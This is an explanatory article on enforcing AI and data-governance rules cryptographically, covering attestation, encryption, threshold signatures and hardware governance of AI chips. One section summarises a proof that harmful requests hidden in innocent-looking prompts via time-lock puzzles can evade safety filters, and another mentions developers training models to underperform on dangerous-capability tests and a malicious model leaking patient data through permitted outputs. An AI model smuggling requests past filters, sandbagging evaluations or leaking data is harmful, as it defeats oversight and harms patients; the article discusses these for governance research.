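# Policy-bound compute: enforcing AI governance rules cryptographically across organisations and jurisdictions

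## What it means to bind computing to a policy

Policy-bound compute is computing infrastructure that runs a workload, or releases the decryption keys the workload needs, only if cryptographic checks show that the workload meets set rules. A rule might specify the only program that may read a set of medical records, the kind of chip it must run on, when permission ends, or who may see the output. This matters most when several organisations must compute something together but don't want to rely on trusting each other. For example, one might hold the data, another might own the AI model, and a third might rent out the machines, and they may answer to courts in different countries.

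"Policy-bound compute" is not a standard term. Engineers built most of its parts under the name confidential computing, which means running programs in isolated areas of a processor to protect data while it is in use. Other work uses similar phrases for narrower ideas. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for economies of software agents, uses "Compute Fabric" for a layer that runs small services on protected hardware. *Policy-Bound Governance for Privacy-Preserving Multi-Agent AI Systems Across Multiple Service Providers* (Niranjan M M, 2026) applies "policy-bound governance" to privacy rules that follow data between AI suppliers. The general idea covers any cryptographic check, whether it relies on special hardware or on mathematics alone.

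### Contract, admission check, continuous control

Rules over computing come in three strengths, which differ in when they act. Most organisations today rely on a contract backed by audit: the parties sign an agreement and transfer the data, and an auditor may check the logs a year later. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) observe in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* that even European data spaces, schemes for sharing data between organisations under common terms, still work largely this way, and that checking compliance is difficult and costly. In *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC) Sovereignty-Aware Systems by Design*, Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026) imagine a regulator who asks why a system allowed an operation, under which rule, and who could have stopped it. If the only way to find out is to read the platform's settings and logs, somebody has to reconstruct the decision from records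 that may be incomplete and rules that may have changed since.

Governments are in a similar position with AI training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the approaches of the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three rely on computing figures reported by developers and have no independent technical way to check them.

An admission check acts earlier, while the data is still encrypted. The key holder releases the key only after a machine has proved what it is and what it is running, so an operator who skips the check has only ciphertext. Once the key is released, the check no longer constrains the job. Fenoglio and Treleaven base their own proposal on this division. Organisations present signed credentials at one another's boundaries, where permission to enter is decided, while each organisation's own systems handle quotas, risk scores and similar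 controls.

Continuous control keeps acting while the job runs. Thijsman and colleagues built a prototype in which the participants first negotiate a manifest, a file that lists who takes part, which programs run, which data each program may read and who receives each output. The machine then rejects any attempt to replace the manifest and includes it in the evidence that every participant checks before sending anything. Each participant's program runs in its own sandbox and can pass data only along the listed channels. The prototype is early work, and it does not encrypt network connections or check cryptographically that participants are who they claim to be. Other researchers want to build this kind of control into chips, for instance with expiring licences that a chip would need to keep working at full speed.

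The stronger forms are harder for a dishonest party to evade, but they cover fewer rules. A court can work out what a contract means by "for research in the public interest", but software can't. Fenoglio and Treleaven therefore encode only the constraints that a machine can decide and leave the others to people.

### What the parties fear from one another

The data owner fears that records will leak, or that someone will use them for a purpose nobody agreed to. The other data owners are also a potential threat. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview*, the threat analysis for a commercial service of this kind, covers a participant who feeds in skewed data to learn about the other participants' data.

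The model owner risks theft, possibly by a customer. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation, gives the example of a manufacturer that ships a machine-learning model inside a device and wants to hide the model's details from attackers, possibly including the device's buyer. The machine operator has the opposite worry, because it hosts code it cannot inspect. Thijsman and colleagues describe an earlier system, AccTEE, that confines the guest's code to protect the host and keeps a verifiable record of the resources the guest used, to avoid billing disputes.

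Regulators fear false or missing reports. Ansari adds that export controls on AI chips depend on some way to learn who uses a chip after its sale, but do not provide one.

Every other party relies on the chip maker's keys, so the chip maker fears that somebody will extract a key from a chip and sign false statements in its name.

### From hashes to remote attestation

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one byte of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A digital signature ties a message to a key. The holder of a private key signs the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or device. Certificates form chains that start from a root key the checker already trusts, and each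 key in the chain is used to sign the certificate for the next.

In a hardware root of trust, the chain extends into a physical chip. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, and the family key signs a certificate for each chip. The chip derives its signing key from secrets fused into the silicon at the factory and from the version numbers of its firmware (its built-in low-level software). The same chip with older firmware therefore signs with a different key, so a remote checker can reject machines that lack security updates.

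The chip uses this key to authenticate a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside. In current server chips from AMD and Intel, a TEE can hold a whole virtual machine, a complete simulated computer. Ordinarily the hypervisor, the operator's software that runs virtual machines, can read everything inside them. AMD's design protects against a hostile hypervisor. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and detects tampering with the contents. The design does not guarantee that the job will run, since the operator can always switch the machine off.

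To show what is inside a TEE, the chip computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software loaded into it. AMD's secure processor builds this up one page of memory at a time. In simplified form, with $m_i$ for the running value after page $i$,

$$m_i = \mathrm{SHA384}\big(m_{i-1} \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA384}(\mathrm{page}_i) \,\|\, \mathrm{address}_i \,\|\, \mathrm{type}_i \,\|\, \mathrm{permissions}_i\big)$$

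where SHA384 is a standard hash function and the bars mean joining the items end to end. Each value contains the one before, so the final measurement depends on every byte, on where each page sits and on the order of loading. It usually covers the firmware, the operating-system kernel, the first small file system and the start-up settings. Anything the machine loads later from a disk or a network is outside it.

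Remote attestation sends that measurement to a distant party in a statement signed by the chip. Birkholz and colleagues name three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence against the chip maker's certificates and a list of expected values. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for example by sending a medical record. The attester can collect the result and present it like a passport, or the relying party can receive the raw evidence and pass it to the verifier, as an employer orders a background check. One organisation can also be both verifier and relying party, so that one fewer outside party is involved.

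Attestations vary widely in how much they cover. Thijsman and colleagues distinguish four levels: the hardware, the platform firmware, the guest's kernel, and everything above it, including the application. They report that, in their most basic form, deployed systems mostly cover the hardware and firmware, and customers often learn little about the code that runs. Policy-bound compute needs attestation to cover all four levels, because the rules are nearly always about the application.

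### Two hospitals, a laboratory and a rented machine

Suppose a hospital in Italy and another in Finland let a laboratory run its scan-reading model on their records. The laboratory will not reveal the model, the hospitals will not hand over the records, and the computing happens in another company's data centre. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* describes a service for the same division of roles, in which data owners, program authors and machine operators are all "separate, mutually distrusting parties".

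Binding computing to a policy begins with a written rule. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), which created the European Health Data Space, provides a real model for such a rule. *Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and secure processing environments* explains that a national health data body can issue a permit to use records inside a "secure processing environment", in anonymised form or, where necessary, with names replaced by codes. These provisions apply to most kinds of data from March 2029, according to Chambers' *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted*. In the example, the permit lets the laboratory run version 3 of its model on chest scans from both hospitals until 30 June, for research on early diagnosis. The hardware must have current security updates, and only totals may leave the machine.

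*A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Cansiz et al., 2025) proposes that the hospital turn its permit into code by writing the conditions as a "policy object", a small program that takes in evidence and issues a permission. In the paper's own hospital example, the evidence is a set of signatures and a payment receipt, and the hospital can add proof that the receiving machine is a trusted execution environment (TEE). The version, expiry date and hardware status are easy to express in code, but the purpose, "research on early diagnosis", is not and stays in the contract.

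Software can also enforce rules about jurisdiction, though not always in the way a lawyer would expect. One policy in *A Secure, Confidential, and Verifiable Decision Support System* (2025) admits only a medical hub located in Italy, and the software applies it by reading attributes in the requester's certificate. The check is therefore only as reliable as the office that issued the certificate.

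Next the parties agree on the software. The hospitals' engineers, or an auditor they both accept, review the source code of the program that will load the model, read the scans and write the totals. They then build the program and compute the measurement that the chip should report. Every build must be identical byte for byte, and a timestamp left in one file is enough to make two builds differ. The hospitals cannot read the model. They can only fix its hash, which ensures that they get the same model every time but does not show how it behaves, so the reviewed program has to limit what information can get out.

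The operator then starts the virtual machine, and the chip measures it. Each hospital sends a new random number. The program inside the TEE creates a key pair for its encrypted connections, hashes the random number together with the public key, and places the result in the 64 bytes that the attestation report reserves for such data. The hospital can tell from the signed report that the evidence is fresh and that its connection ends inside this particular TEE.

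To check the policy, the verifier first traces the certificates back to its own stored copy of the chip maker's root key, confirms that none has been revoked, and checks the report's signature. A valid signature proves only that the report came from a genuine chip, so the verifier also compares the measurement with the approved one, confirms that debugging is off, and rejects firmware below a minimum version. In the example, the two hospitals and the laboratory each run this check themselves. They need not share a policy or a legal system, because each can independently refuse to release its secret.

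Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a working two-party version on rented Google machines. A client holds confidential prompts, and a specialist firm holds a private adapter, a small add-on that tunes a public language model to one task. Client and specialist each verified the service in 144 sessions across 12 restarts. Before one later test, an automatic update changed three entries in the boot menu. The hardware's security status was still current and there had been no attack, but the measurements no longer matched the approved values, so the verifier rejected the service before the specialist's key was released. An admission check should work this way, but it means that any routine update can stop the service until the parties approve new values.

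Operators should not decide whether their own machines pass verification. Google's service lets customers choose Intel as the verifier instead. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed a set-up in which Intel was the verifier and the protected resources were in Amazon's cloud. It reported configuration problems but no major vulnerabilities, and concluded that customers did not need to trust Google implicitly.

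In attested key release, owners hand over a decryption key only after an attestation has passed a policy check. The laboratory first releases the key for its model, and the program decrypts the model inside the TEE. When the model is ready, the hospitals release the keys for their scans. Li and colleagues used the same order. Data owners can also split one key into shares, so that the whole key exists only inside an approved machine.

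During the run, the chip keeps the memory encrypted while the approved program does whatever it was written to do. If the parties have also locked in a manifest of the kind Thijsman and colleagues propose, the laboratory's code can reach only the scans and outputs listed there. The manifest doesn't control what information the code puts in those outputs, so a malicious model could hide a patient's details in the last digits of a permitted score, and the sandbox would let the score through. Google Cloud expects the program itself to guard against some such leaks with differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person.

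Each decision is recorded in a log. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which every entry contains a cryptographic commitment to the earlier ones, so that changing an old entry invalidates all later ones. A regulator can then rerun the policy on the recorded inputs and check whether the decision is the same. The log does not show events that nobody recorded, and an operator could delete the newest entries without detection unless someone outside keeps a copy of the latest hash.

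Permission can also end early. In Kassem and colleagues' design, the hospital changes only the policy object, and the unchanged software that guards its data refuses the next request. The chip maker can also revoke a chip's certificate. Neither step removes keys from a machine that already holds them, so Li and colleagues limit how long a session lasts and Google issues short-lived tokens. None of these measures can recall results that have already left the machine.

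The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly and honestly for the guarantee to hold. The people behind these components, who change from step to step, matter as much.

| Step | Who has to be honest or careful | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule into code | The permit authority, and the hospitals' lawyers and programmers | The system enforces the wrong rule |
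| Approved hash | Whoever reviews and builds the program | A program with a back door gets onto the approved list |
| Attestation report | The chip maker, and the operator as keeper of the building | Forged reports, or secrets read out of the hardware |
| Policy check | The verifier, and whoever supplies the expected values | The wrong machine passes |
| Key release | Each hospital and the laboratory, for its own key | A key goes out with no check |
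| Run | The program's authors; the operator, for keeping the machine on | Leaks through permitted outputs, or no result |
| Log | The program that writes it, and an outside holder of the latest hash | Missing entries |
| Revocation | The key holders and the chip maker | An old permission keeps working |

The table includes the operator even though the design aims to make the operator's honesty unnecessary. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that in most clouds the company that runs the hypervisor also owns the building. The security model does not depend on that company to run the hypervisor honestly, but it does depend on the company not to open the machine and probe the memory. In their view, the customer has replaced trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one, the chip maker. For the two hospitals, the chip maker may well be a foreign company.

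### What an attestation leaves open

Asad and colleagues state the main limit: "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." A chip will measure a program with a back door as accurately as any other. Google Cloud's threat analysis assumes that the data owners have audited the program before granting it access, which may be the hardest step for a hospital without software engineers.

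Even code written in good faith can match its hash and fail to do what the parties agreed. Li and colleagues noticed that an adapter could pass the checks on its structure and still have no effect if a scaling factor in the software was zero. The client would then be paying for a specialised model and getting the unmodified public one. Li and colleagues tested for this separately by comparing the model's outputs with the adapter on, off and scaled to zero.

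Attestation evidence can also go out of date. *HPCCFA* (2026) notes that ordinary attestation records the state of a TEE just after start-up, so it cannot detect a later attack, such as one that runs fragments of the approved program in an order its developers never intended. The paper proposes that a second TEE monitor the processor's activity counters while the program runs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of the evidence depends on the particular TEE, the freshness of the list of approved values, and the chip maker's attestation service. Researchers have broken the hardware before, extracting the secret behind the signing keys on one early generation of AMD's SEV-SNP chips, which is enough to forge reports.

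The rule itself may also be bad. Suppose the permit lets totals leave the machine but sets no minimum group size, and the Finnish hospital has only one patient with a rare lung disease. The total for that disease then describes one person, and the laboratory learns something about that patient that the hospital meant to keep private, even though every hash matches, every signature is valid and the log is complete.

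## What theory says cryptography can and cannot enforce

A data owner can withhold a decryption key until some condition holds, as the two hospitals did. But once someone has the decrypted data (the plaintext), cryptography cannot stop them from copying it or passing it on. Rules about what happens after decryption, such as "use these scans only for research" or "delete them in July", must therefore be enforced by something other than encryption, such as the sealed machine the hospitals used.

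### Conditions inside a ciphertext

With ordinary encryption, the owner must choose in advance whose key will open a file. Attribute-based encryption lets the owner encrypt the file under a condition instead, for example "(Italian hospital or Finnish hospital) and cleared for June". An authority issues each user a private key that encodes their attributes, and the key opens the file only if those attributes satisfy the condition. The owner doesn't need to know who the readers will be, and no server has to approve each access.

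The condition is part of the arithmetic, so there is no separate check for an attacker to skip. The scheme locks the file with a random number $s$. To express "and", it picks another random number $s_1$, sets $s_2 = s - s_1$, and attaches $s_1$ to one side of the condition and $s_2$ to the other. Either number alone reveals nothing about $s$. To express "or", it attaches the same number to both alternatives. In the example, $s_1$ goes with "Italian hospital" and also with "Finnish hospital", while $s_2$ goes with "cleared for June". A Finnish hospital with June clearance can use both to unlock the file. To stop a hospital without clearance from teaming up with a cleared company that is not a hospital, the authority blends a different random number into every user's key, so that pieces obtained with two users' keys don't add up to $s$.

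Attribute-based encryption suits rules about who may read data. It depends on the authority that issues keys to grant attributes honestly, and that authority could also make itself a key for any attributes and read everything. Time limits are weak because "June" is only a label, and a user who received a June key can still open the June files in December.

### Why software cannot guard itself

Instead of using the sealed machine, the hospital could try sending the laboratory a program that contains the scans, the key and the rule. It would have to scramble the code so that the laboratory could run it but learn nothing by reading it. Cryptographers call this obfuscation. The ideal is a "virtual black box", where people can learn nothing from the scrambled code that they couldn't learn by feeding it inputs and reading the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility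 of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can achieve this for every program.

Their proof uses two small programs built around long, secret random strings $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$C(x)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } x=\alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad D(P)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(\alpha)=\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The input to $D$ is itself a program. Someone who can only query $C$ and $D$ has almost no chance of guessing $\alpha$, so they see only zeros and can't tell $C$ from a program that always outputs zero. But anyone with the code of $C$ can feed it into $D$ and get a 1. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because the scrambled program must still turn $\alpha$ into $\beta$. The last step of the proof merges $C$ and $D$ into a single program.

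The example is contrived, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge. Scrambling might still work for particular useful programs, or give a weaker guarantee, and cryptographers have since pursued both possibilities. But the same techniques also produced encryption and signature schemes that meet the usual definitions of security, yet anyone who has a program that encrypts or signs with the secret key can compute the key from it. A hospital therefore can't simply assume that scrambling a program's code will keep the key inside it secret.

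Even perfect scrambling would not limit how often a program runs, because anyone can copy software and run the copy, as Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum note in *One-Time Programs* (2008). A user can get around a run counter by saving a copy of the program while the counter is at zero, and around a date check by setting the clock back. A rule such as "run once" therefore needs hardware whose state nobody can reset.

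The hardware can be very simple. Goldwasser and colleagues use a memory device that holds two keys. The user chooses one, the device releases it, and a single tamper-proof bit records the release so that the other key stays locked. In simplified form, the program's author encrypts the program so that running it takes one key for every bit of the input, then stores the "0" key and the "1" key for each bit in a separate device. The user's choices release the keys for exactly one input. Copying the software does not let the user run it on a second input, because the other keys stay locked.

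*One-Time Programs* argues for simple memory devices over a shielded general-purpose processor. The processor uses its secret key at every step, so one leak would defeat all its protection, whereas a memory device never accesses the key that the user doesn't choose. Today's trusted execution environments are much closer to the processor design that the paper argued against. The simpler devices never reached the market, according to a 2022 blog post also called *One-Time Programs*, which describes an attempt to get the same effect from hardware already in phones and cloud services.

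### When one party can walk away

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. It needs no special hardware but is far slower than ordinary computing. Its main weakness is that one party can learn the result first and leave before the others receive it. *Fairness in an Unfair World* (Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an auction in which Alice learns that she has lost, claims a network failure, and comes back with a bid just above the winning one.

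Dachman-Soled's *Revisiting Fairness in MPC* defines a protocol as fair if all parties get the output whenever one does. Cleve's *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) proves that no protocol can guarantee fairness for every function when half the participants may be dishonest.

Cleve considered two parties who exchange messages to agree on a random bit. Each must always have a fallback bit ready in case the other disappears. Before any messages, the two fallback bits are independent, so if they are unbiased they match half the time. By the end they should nearly always match. Somewhere in between the match rate has to rise, and at that point one party can look at its own current bit and quit if it dislikes the value, leaving the other with a skewed fallback. For a protocol of $r$ rounds, Cleve lists $4r+1$ ways of quitting and shows that at least one of them biases the other party's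 bit by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4r+1}$$

or more, where honest parties agree with probability at least $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. If they always agree, $\varepsilon$ is one half, and a ten-round protocol is open to a bias of at least 1.2 percentage points. A thousand rounds bring the minimum down to about 0.01 points. More rounds help, but the bias never shrinks as fast as cryptographers require. The result extends to larger groups because any group splits into two halves, and each half can act as one of Cleve's two parties.

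If a majority of participants are honest, protocols exist that compute any function fairly. Some functions can be computed fairly even without an honest majority. Dachman-Soled cites fair protocols for checking whether everyone said yes that work even if only one participant is honest, and adds one for majority votes in which slightly more than half of the participants are dishonest. Votes among signatories are therefore easier to run fairly than auctions.

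For other functions, Choudhuri and colleagues restore fairness with a public bulletin board, such as a blockchain or the existing public logs of website certificates. The parties first compute an encrypted result, which can be decrypted only with proof that a certain release code has appeared on the board. Each party chooses a secret random part of the code and reveals it only after everyone has the ciphertext. A dishonest party can still collect the other parts and withhold its own, but it has to post the whole code to read the result, and everyone else can then use the code too. Choudhuri and colleagues built a version on Intel's SGX, an earlier kind of trusted execution environment. They also designed one using witness encryption, which lets anyone who can prove a given statement decrypt the message, but described the constructions available in 2017 as "quite inefficient". If the board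 or the hardware fails, the parties lose fairness but their inputs stay private.

*Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) proves that two parties can compute any function fairly if each has a secure processor with a trusted clock. If only one party has such a processor, as when a customer with an ordinary computer deals with a cloud company, fairness is still impossible in general.

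Cryptography alone can restrict who opens a file and keep inputs private during a joint computation. Enforcing an end date or a cap on the number of runs requires either hardware that nobody can rewind or key holders who stay online and can refuse requests. Ensuring that either everyone or no one receives a result generally requires an honest majority of participants or extra machinery, such as a public log combined with trusted hardware.

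### Approval by several signatories

A single online key holder is an obvious target for bribery, coercion and hacking. A threshold signature spreads the power to sign over a group, so that at least $t$ members must take part. The usual method hides the private key $s$ in a random polynomial $f$ of degree $t-1$, with $f(0)=s$, and gives signatory $i$ the value $f(i)$. Any $t$ of these values determine the polynomial and therefore $s$. With only $t-1$ values, every possible $s$ remains equally likely.

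The signatories never reassemble the key. In the BLS signature scheme, for example, an ordinary signature on a message $m$ is $H(m)^s$, where $H$ turns the message into an element of a mathematical group. Each signatory computes $H(m)^{f(i)}$, and anyone can combine $t$ of these:

$$\prod_i \big(H(m)^{f(i)}\big)^{\lambda_i} = H(m)^{\sum_i \lambda_i f(i)} = H(m)^s$$

The $\lambda_i$ are public numbers that depend only on which signatories took part. A chip then checks one signature against one public key. The signatories need to create their shares jointly, because anyone who ever held all of $s$ could sign alone. The finished signature doesn't reveal who signed, so a group that wants to record the signers could have the chip count separate signatures instead.

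Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose such joint approval for AI training in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Their design seals each AI chip in with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, that checks the chip's activity against rules. This processor could block a large training run unless all, or a majority, of a set of governments had signed an approval for that run. A signature covers only the signed message, so the message would have to specify the code, the chips, the maximum amount of computation and an expiry date, or the developer could reuse the approval for something else. Governments could then withdraw permission by not renewing it, which is more reliable than sending a "stop" message because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, a chip's owner can block such a message but cannot forge a renewal.

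The number of required signatures is a trade-off between deadlock and collusion. Suppose there are five signatories, each reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least $t$ are reachable is

$$\sum_{k=t}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.95^{k}\,0.05^{5-k}$$

| Signatures required | Chance that enough signatories are reachable | Who can approve a run | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
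| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | Any three | Any three |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | Any four | Any two |
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | Only all five together | Any one |

Under the three-of-five rule, three signatories can collude to approve a run that the other two would have refused. Under the five-of-five rule, any signatory can veto a run, whether because it objects or because it wants a concession on something else. The percentages apply to a single moment, so if a run can wait a few days for an absent signatory, requiring unanimity mostly just delays it. The percentages are also optimistic, because absences are unlikely to be independent in a diplomatic crisis and a reachable government may still refuse.

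Vetoes are more dangerous for updates than for training runs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working. If updates needed all five signatures, one government could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. As a fallback, they suggest a fixed set of basic permissions that a chip keeps when its rules expire, but mistakes in those permissions would be hard to correct later. A treaty could instead require fewer signatures for security fixes. But a "security fix" can contain anything, including a back door, so fewer signatures would be enough to install any update unless the chip could tell harmless updates from harmful ones. The original version of the design called for limits on what future updates could contain. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this is probably not feasible, at least at first, because somebody would have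 to define "back door" precisely enough for firmware to recognise one.

### Which rules a machine can check

Rules about software identity, chip identity and expiry dates are easy to enforce cryptographically, as in the hospitals' permit, though an expiry date also needs a clock that the operator can't change.

Rules about cumulative computation require a running count of operations. In Petrie and colleagues' scheme, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to every intermediate result, recording how many arithmetic operations went into it. Processors add up these counts as results move between chips, and can finally confirm that a model took fewer than a given number of operations without revealing the exact figure. A developer could also prove that a forbidden run did not happen by showing that receipts for permitted work account for the data centre's whole capacity.

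Even an exact count can miss some of the computation behind a system. If another model used a lot of computation to produce the training data, the count for the new training run leaves that work out. A developer can also split one large system into several networks, each of which handles some of the inputs, and train them as separate runs below the limit. The chips have no straightforward way to detect that the networks belong together. Ansari adds that a developer can get around a threshold by fine-tuning an existing model or by spreading a run across organisations that report separately.

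Rules about purpose, harm and proportionality are harder to enforce with cryptography. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips that search a computer system for security holes. The computation is the same whether the user intends to repair the holes or exploit them, so monitoring on the chip cannot reveal the difference. Proportionality is harder still, because someone must judge whether a benefit justifies an intrusion, and people disagree about that even when they have all the facts.

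People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, as the reason machines can't check such rules. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The proof builds a program that runs some other program $P$ and then, if $P$ finishes, does something harmful. A perfect detector of harmful programs would reveal whether $P$ finishes, and Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can determine this for every $P$.

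Rice's theorem restricts policy-bound compute less than it might seem to. A checker may answer "don't know", and the key holder can treat that as a no. Engineers can also prove properties of a particular program, or write it in a restricted style that makes the proof easy. An AI model of fixed size with inputs and outputs of limited length has only finitely many behaviours, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, although testing them all would be infeasible. The theorem also doesn't explain why rules about purpose are hard to enforce, because the user's intention is not part of the program's behaviour.

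A more recent result concerns filters, which inspect the prompts going into a language model or the answers coming out. Ball, Gluch and colleagues, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), proved that for some models no prompt filter much faster than the model itself can work. They assume that secure time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles that are quick to set but slow to solve. A standard one asks for

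$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large secret primes. Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to square $t$ times in sequence, and extra processors don't help.

An attacker encrypts a harmful request so that solving a puzzle unlocks it. The puzzle and the ciphertext together look like random bits. Language models write by choosing at random among likely next words, so the attacker uses these bits to make the choices while generating an innocent-looking prompt. The target model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter with much less computing time than the target model can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

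The theorem proves that such models exist, though Ball and colleagues grant that theirs may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses often become real, and cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that once seemed theoretical and cost its victims over $60 million in 2016. The theorem gives no failure rate for any filter now in use, but it matters more when a participant might deliberately build a bad model, as the laboratory could, since the hospitals cannot read its model. In another version of the theorem, the model and a malicious user share a secret key, and the filter fails even if it has more computing time than the model. All these results concern filters that cannot see the model's internal numbers. The theorem does not rule out inspection by an agreed program inside a trusted execution environment, which could read those numbers without revealing them to the hospitals, but this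 would help only if someone knows what the program should look for.

### Proxies and their costs

A regulator can base rules on something measurable that tends to accompany the danger and leave judgements about harm to people, so it may not need a machine that can make those judgements. A rule could require every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation to pass a fixed set of safety tests. Petrie and colleagues also suggest exempting clusters too small to do much damage, and having authorities sign workloads they have already examined. Signing avoids Rice's theorem altogether, because the chip only has to check that a program has been approved.

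This reply works well for many rules, and existing law already depends on it. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. But a proxy catches harmless work and misses some harmful work, and it becomes less accurate over time. Ansari notes that the EU's threshold is fixed, while the computation used to train leading models grew about 350-million-fold over 13 years. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same computation. Someone therefore has to keep revising the threshold, which again raises the question of how many signatures a revision needs.

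People can also game a proxy. If a model must stay below a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, its developer can train it to underperform on the test, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Regulators can set lower limits to leave a margin for evasion, but this blocks more legitimate work.

The hospitals face the same choice on a smaller scale. To protect the one Finnish patient with a rare lung disease, they could forbid any total that covers fewer than ten people. A machine can easily enforce that rule, but research on rare diseases suffers most from it. The rule can also still reveal one patient's figure. A total for eleven patients and a total for the ten of them under 80 would both be allowed, and subtracting one from the other gives the figure for the eleventh.

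Where no proxy is good enough, Petrie and colleagues fall back on human inspection. An inspector could read the detailed records in a controlled room while the developer watches, and take away only what they can remember.

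## Prototypes that carry rules between organisations

Even when a machine can check a rule, applying one organisation's rule on another organisation's computers is a separate problem. Within a single company, applying rules automatically is routine. When an employee tries to open a file, a program called a policy engine checks the employee's identity against the company's current rules and decides whether to allow it. Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar are well-known tools for this. Google's Zanzibar does a similar job across Google's services, using one shared record of who may access what.

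Fenoglio and Treleaven argue that such tools don't carry over to independent organisations, because they rely on a shared identity system, a shared copy of the current rules, or a central service that decides each request. Suppose the Finnish hospital's rules admit any "senior researcher". The Italian hospital's engine has no list of Finland's senior researchers, and the title may mean something else in Italy. Engineers usually write a translation between the two systems. Ten organisations would need 45 translations, one for each pair, and each can break when either side changes its software. As exceptions accumulate, the federation becomes a collection of separate agreements, which Fenoglio and Treleaven call "federation drift".

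They also point to a gap in the rules about results. A partner with permission to help train a model may also get access to its predictions and accuracy figures because nobody wrote a separate rule for them. These outputs can reveal facts about patients whose records never left the hospital.

A group that trusts one operator can avoid most of this by letting that operator run a common system, and Fenoglio and Treleaven accept that such a system may be enough. They designed Federated Computing as Code for groups that can't agree on an operator, for instance because partners come and go or answer to different governments.

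### A permission that travels with the request

Suppose a hospital uses Federated Computing as Code to let a clinic train a model on one dataset for one study. The dataset, the study, the type of operation and the dates are known when the hospital grants permission, so a program at the hospital's boundary can check them from the request alone. Patient consent and limits on the number of requests depend on the hospital's own records, so its internal systems handle those. The boundary program can enforce a time window, such as "only in June, during office hours", but not a deadline such as "file a report within 24 hours of finishing", because it keeps no history of earlier events.

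Permission to enter depends on three pieces of cryptography. The first is a key pair for each organisation. An organisation proves that it controls its private key when it connects, and its partners enter the matching public key in a register. Each site keeps its own copy of the public keys it trusts, so requests still go through if the register is offline.

The second piece is a capability token, a signed credential that lists what its holder may do. The issuer turns its written rules into a short list of permitted requests, each of the form

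$$\tau = (r, a, s, c)$$

where $r$ is the resource, $a$ the action, $s$ the scope and $c$ any further restrictions. The Finnish hospital could issue the laboratory a token with the entry (chest scans, train, early-diagnosis study, totals only until 30 June). It signs the list together with a fingerprint of the laboratory's public key.

The third piece is proof of possession. For every request, the laboratory signs the web address, the type of request and a fresh random number with its private key. A thief who copies the token can't produce this signature.

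The boundary program then verifies the issuer's signature on the token and that the laboratory's signature matches the key named in the token, and looks for an entry that covers the request. If any step fails, it refuses the request. It doesn't contact the issuer or any other central service, and two sites with the same trusted keys will give the same answer to the same request.

The drawback is that an issuer cannot quickly cancel a token. A site that contacts nobody will keep accepting the token until it expires. The issuer can replace its signing key, but the sites then have to stop trusting the old one, which cancels every other token signed with it. Very short-lived tokens would help, but the laboratory would have to keep requesting new ones from the issuer, and an outage at the issuer would stop the work. Fenoglio and Treleaven suggest sending the sites lists of cancelled tokens, but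 acknowledge that this brings back some of the shared state that the design was meant to remove.

### What the tests on handwritten digits covered

Fenoglio and Treleaven built a proof of concept and published the code. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, in place of medical scans, with even and odd digits standing for different groups of patients.

They ran three acceptance tests. In the first, administrators of two hospitals both had to approve a shared project before the system would create it. In the second, the boundary program had to admit a request for aggregated tumour measurements and refuse three others: one with the wrong purpose, one for a patient group the token didn't cover, and one from an intruder who presented someone else's token with a different key. The third test covered predictions. The system classified an image only if the user's token covered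 the right group, and it hid any answer outside that group.

The tests checked the program's logic. To pass, it had to give the same answer each time to the same inputs and refuse whenever a signature was missing or wrong. Fenoglio and Treleaven report no response times and did not test the system under heavy load or with many projects at once.

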